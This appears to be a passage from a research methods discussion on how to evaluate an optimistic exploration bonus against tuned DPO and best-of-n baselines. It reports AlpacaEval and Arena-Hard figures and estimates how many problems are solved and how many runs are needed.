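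To test the bonus fairly, researchers should tune DPO as much as the method with the bonus, including its learning rate and β, and compare the two at equal KL divergence and response length. They should also include a control that spends the same amount of compute on generating more responses. Dong and colleagues trained a model without an optimistic bonus, using the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. When Xie and colleagues evaluated that model, it scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval, above XPO's 29.35%, but 23.1% on Arena-Hard, below XPO's 27.2%. It required four times as many responses as XPO, so a bonus could still be useful if it achieves similar results with fewer labels or less compute.

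The most direct outcome to measure is how many problems the model solves at least once during training. Suppose the starting model solves each of 500 problems once in 1,000 attempts, and each method generates 200 responses per problem. Without learning, passive sampling would find a correct answer to about 18% of the problems. If a bonus doubled the chance of success on each attempt, that figure would rise to 33%. Each percentage would have a sampling error of about 2 points, so the difference would be easy to detect.

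Comparing methods on chat benchmarks takes more runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, which is roughly consistent with Xie and colleagues' warning, detecting a true gain of 2 points with 80% probability takes about nine runs of each method.

If exploration causes a gain, the model should find more correct answers before its final score improves. Similar gains at every difficulty level would suggest another cause, such as larger training steps.
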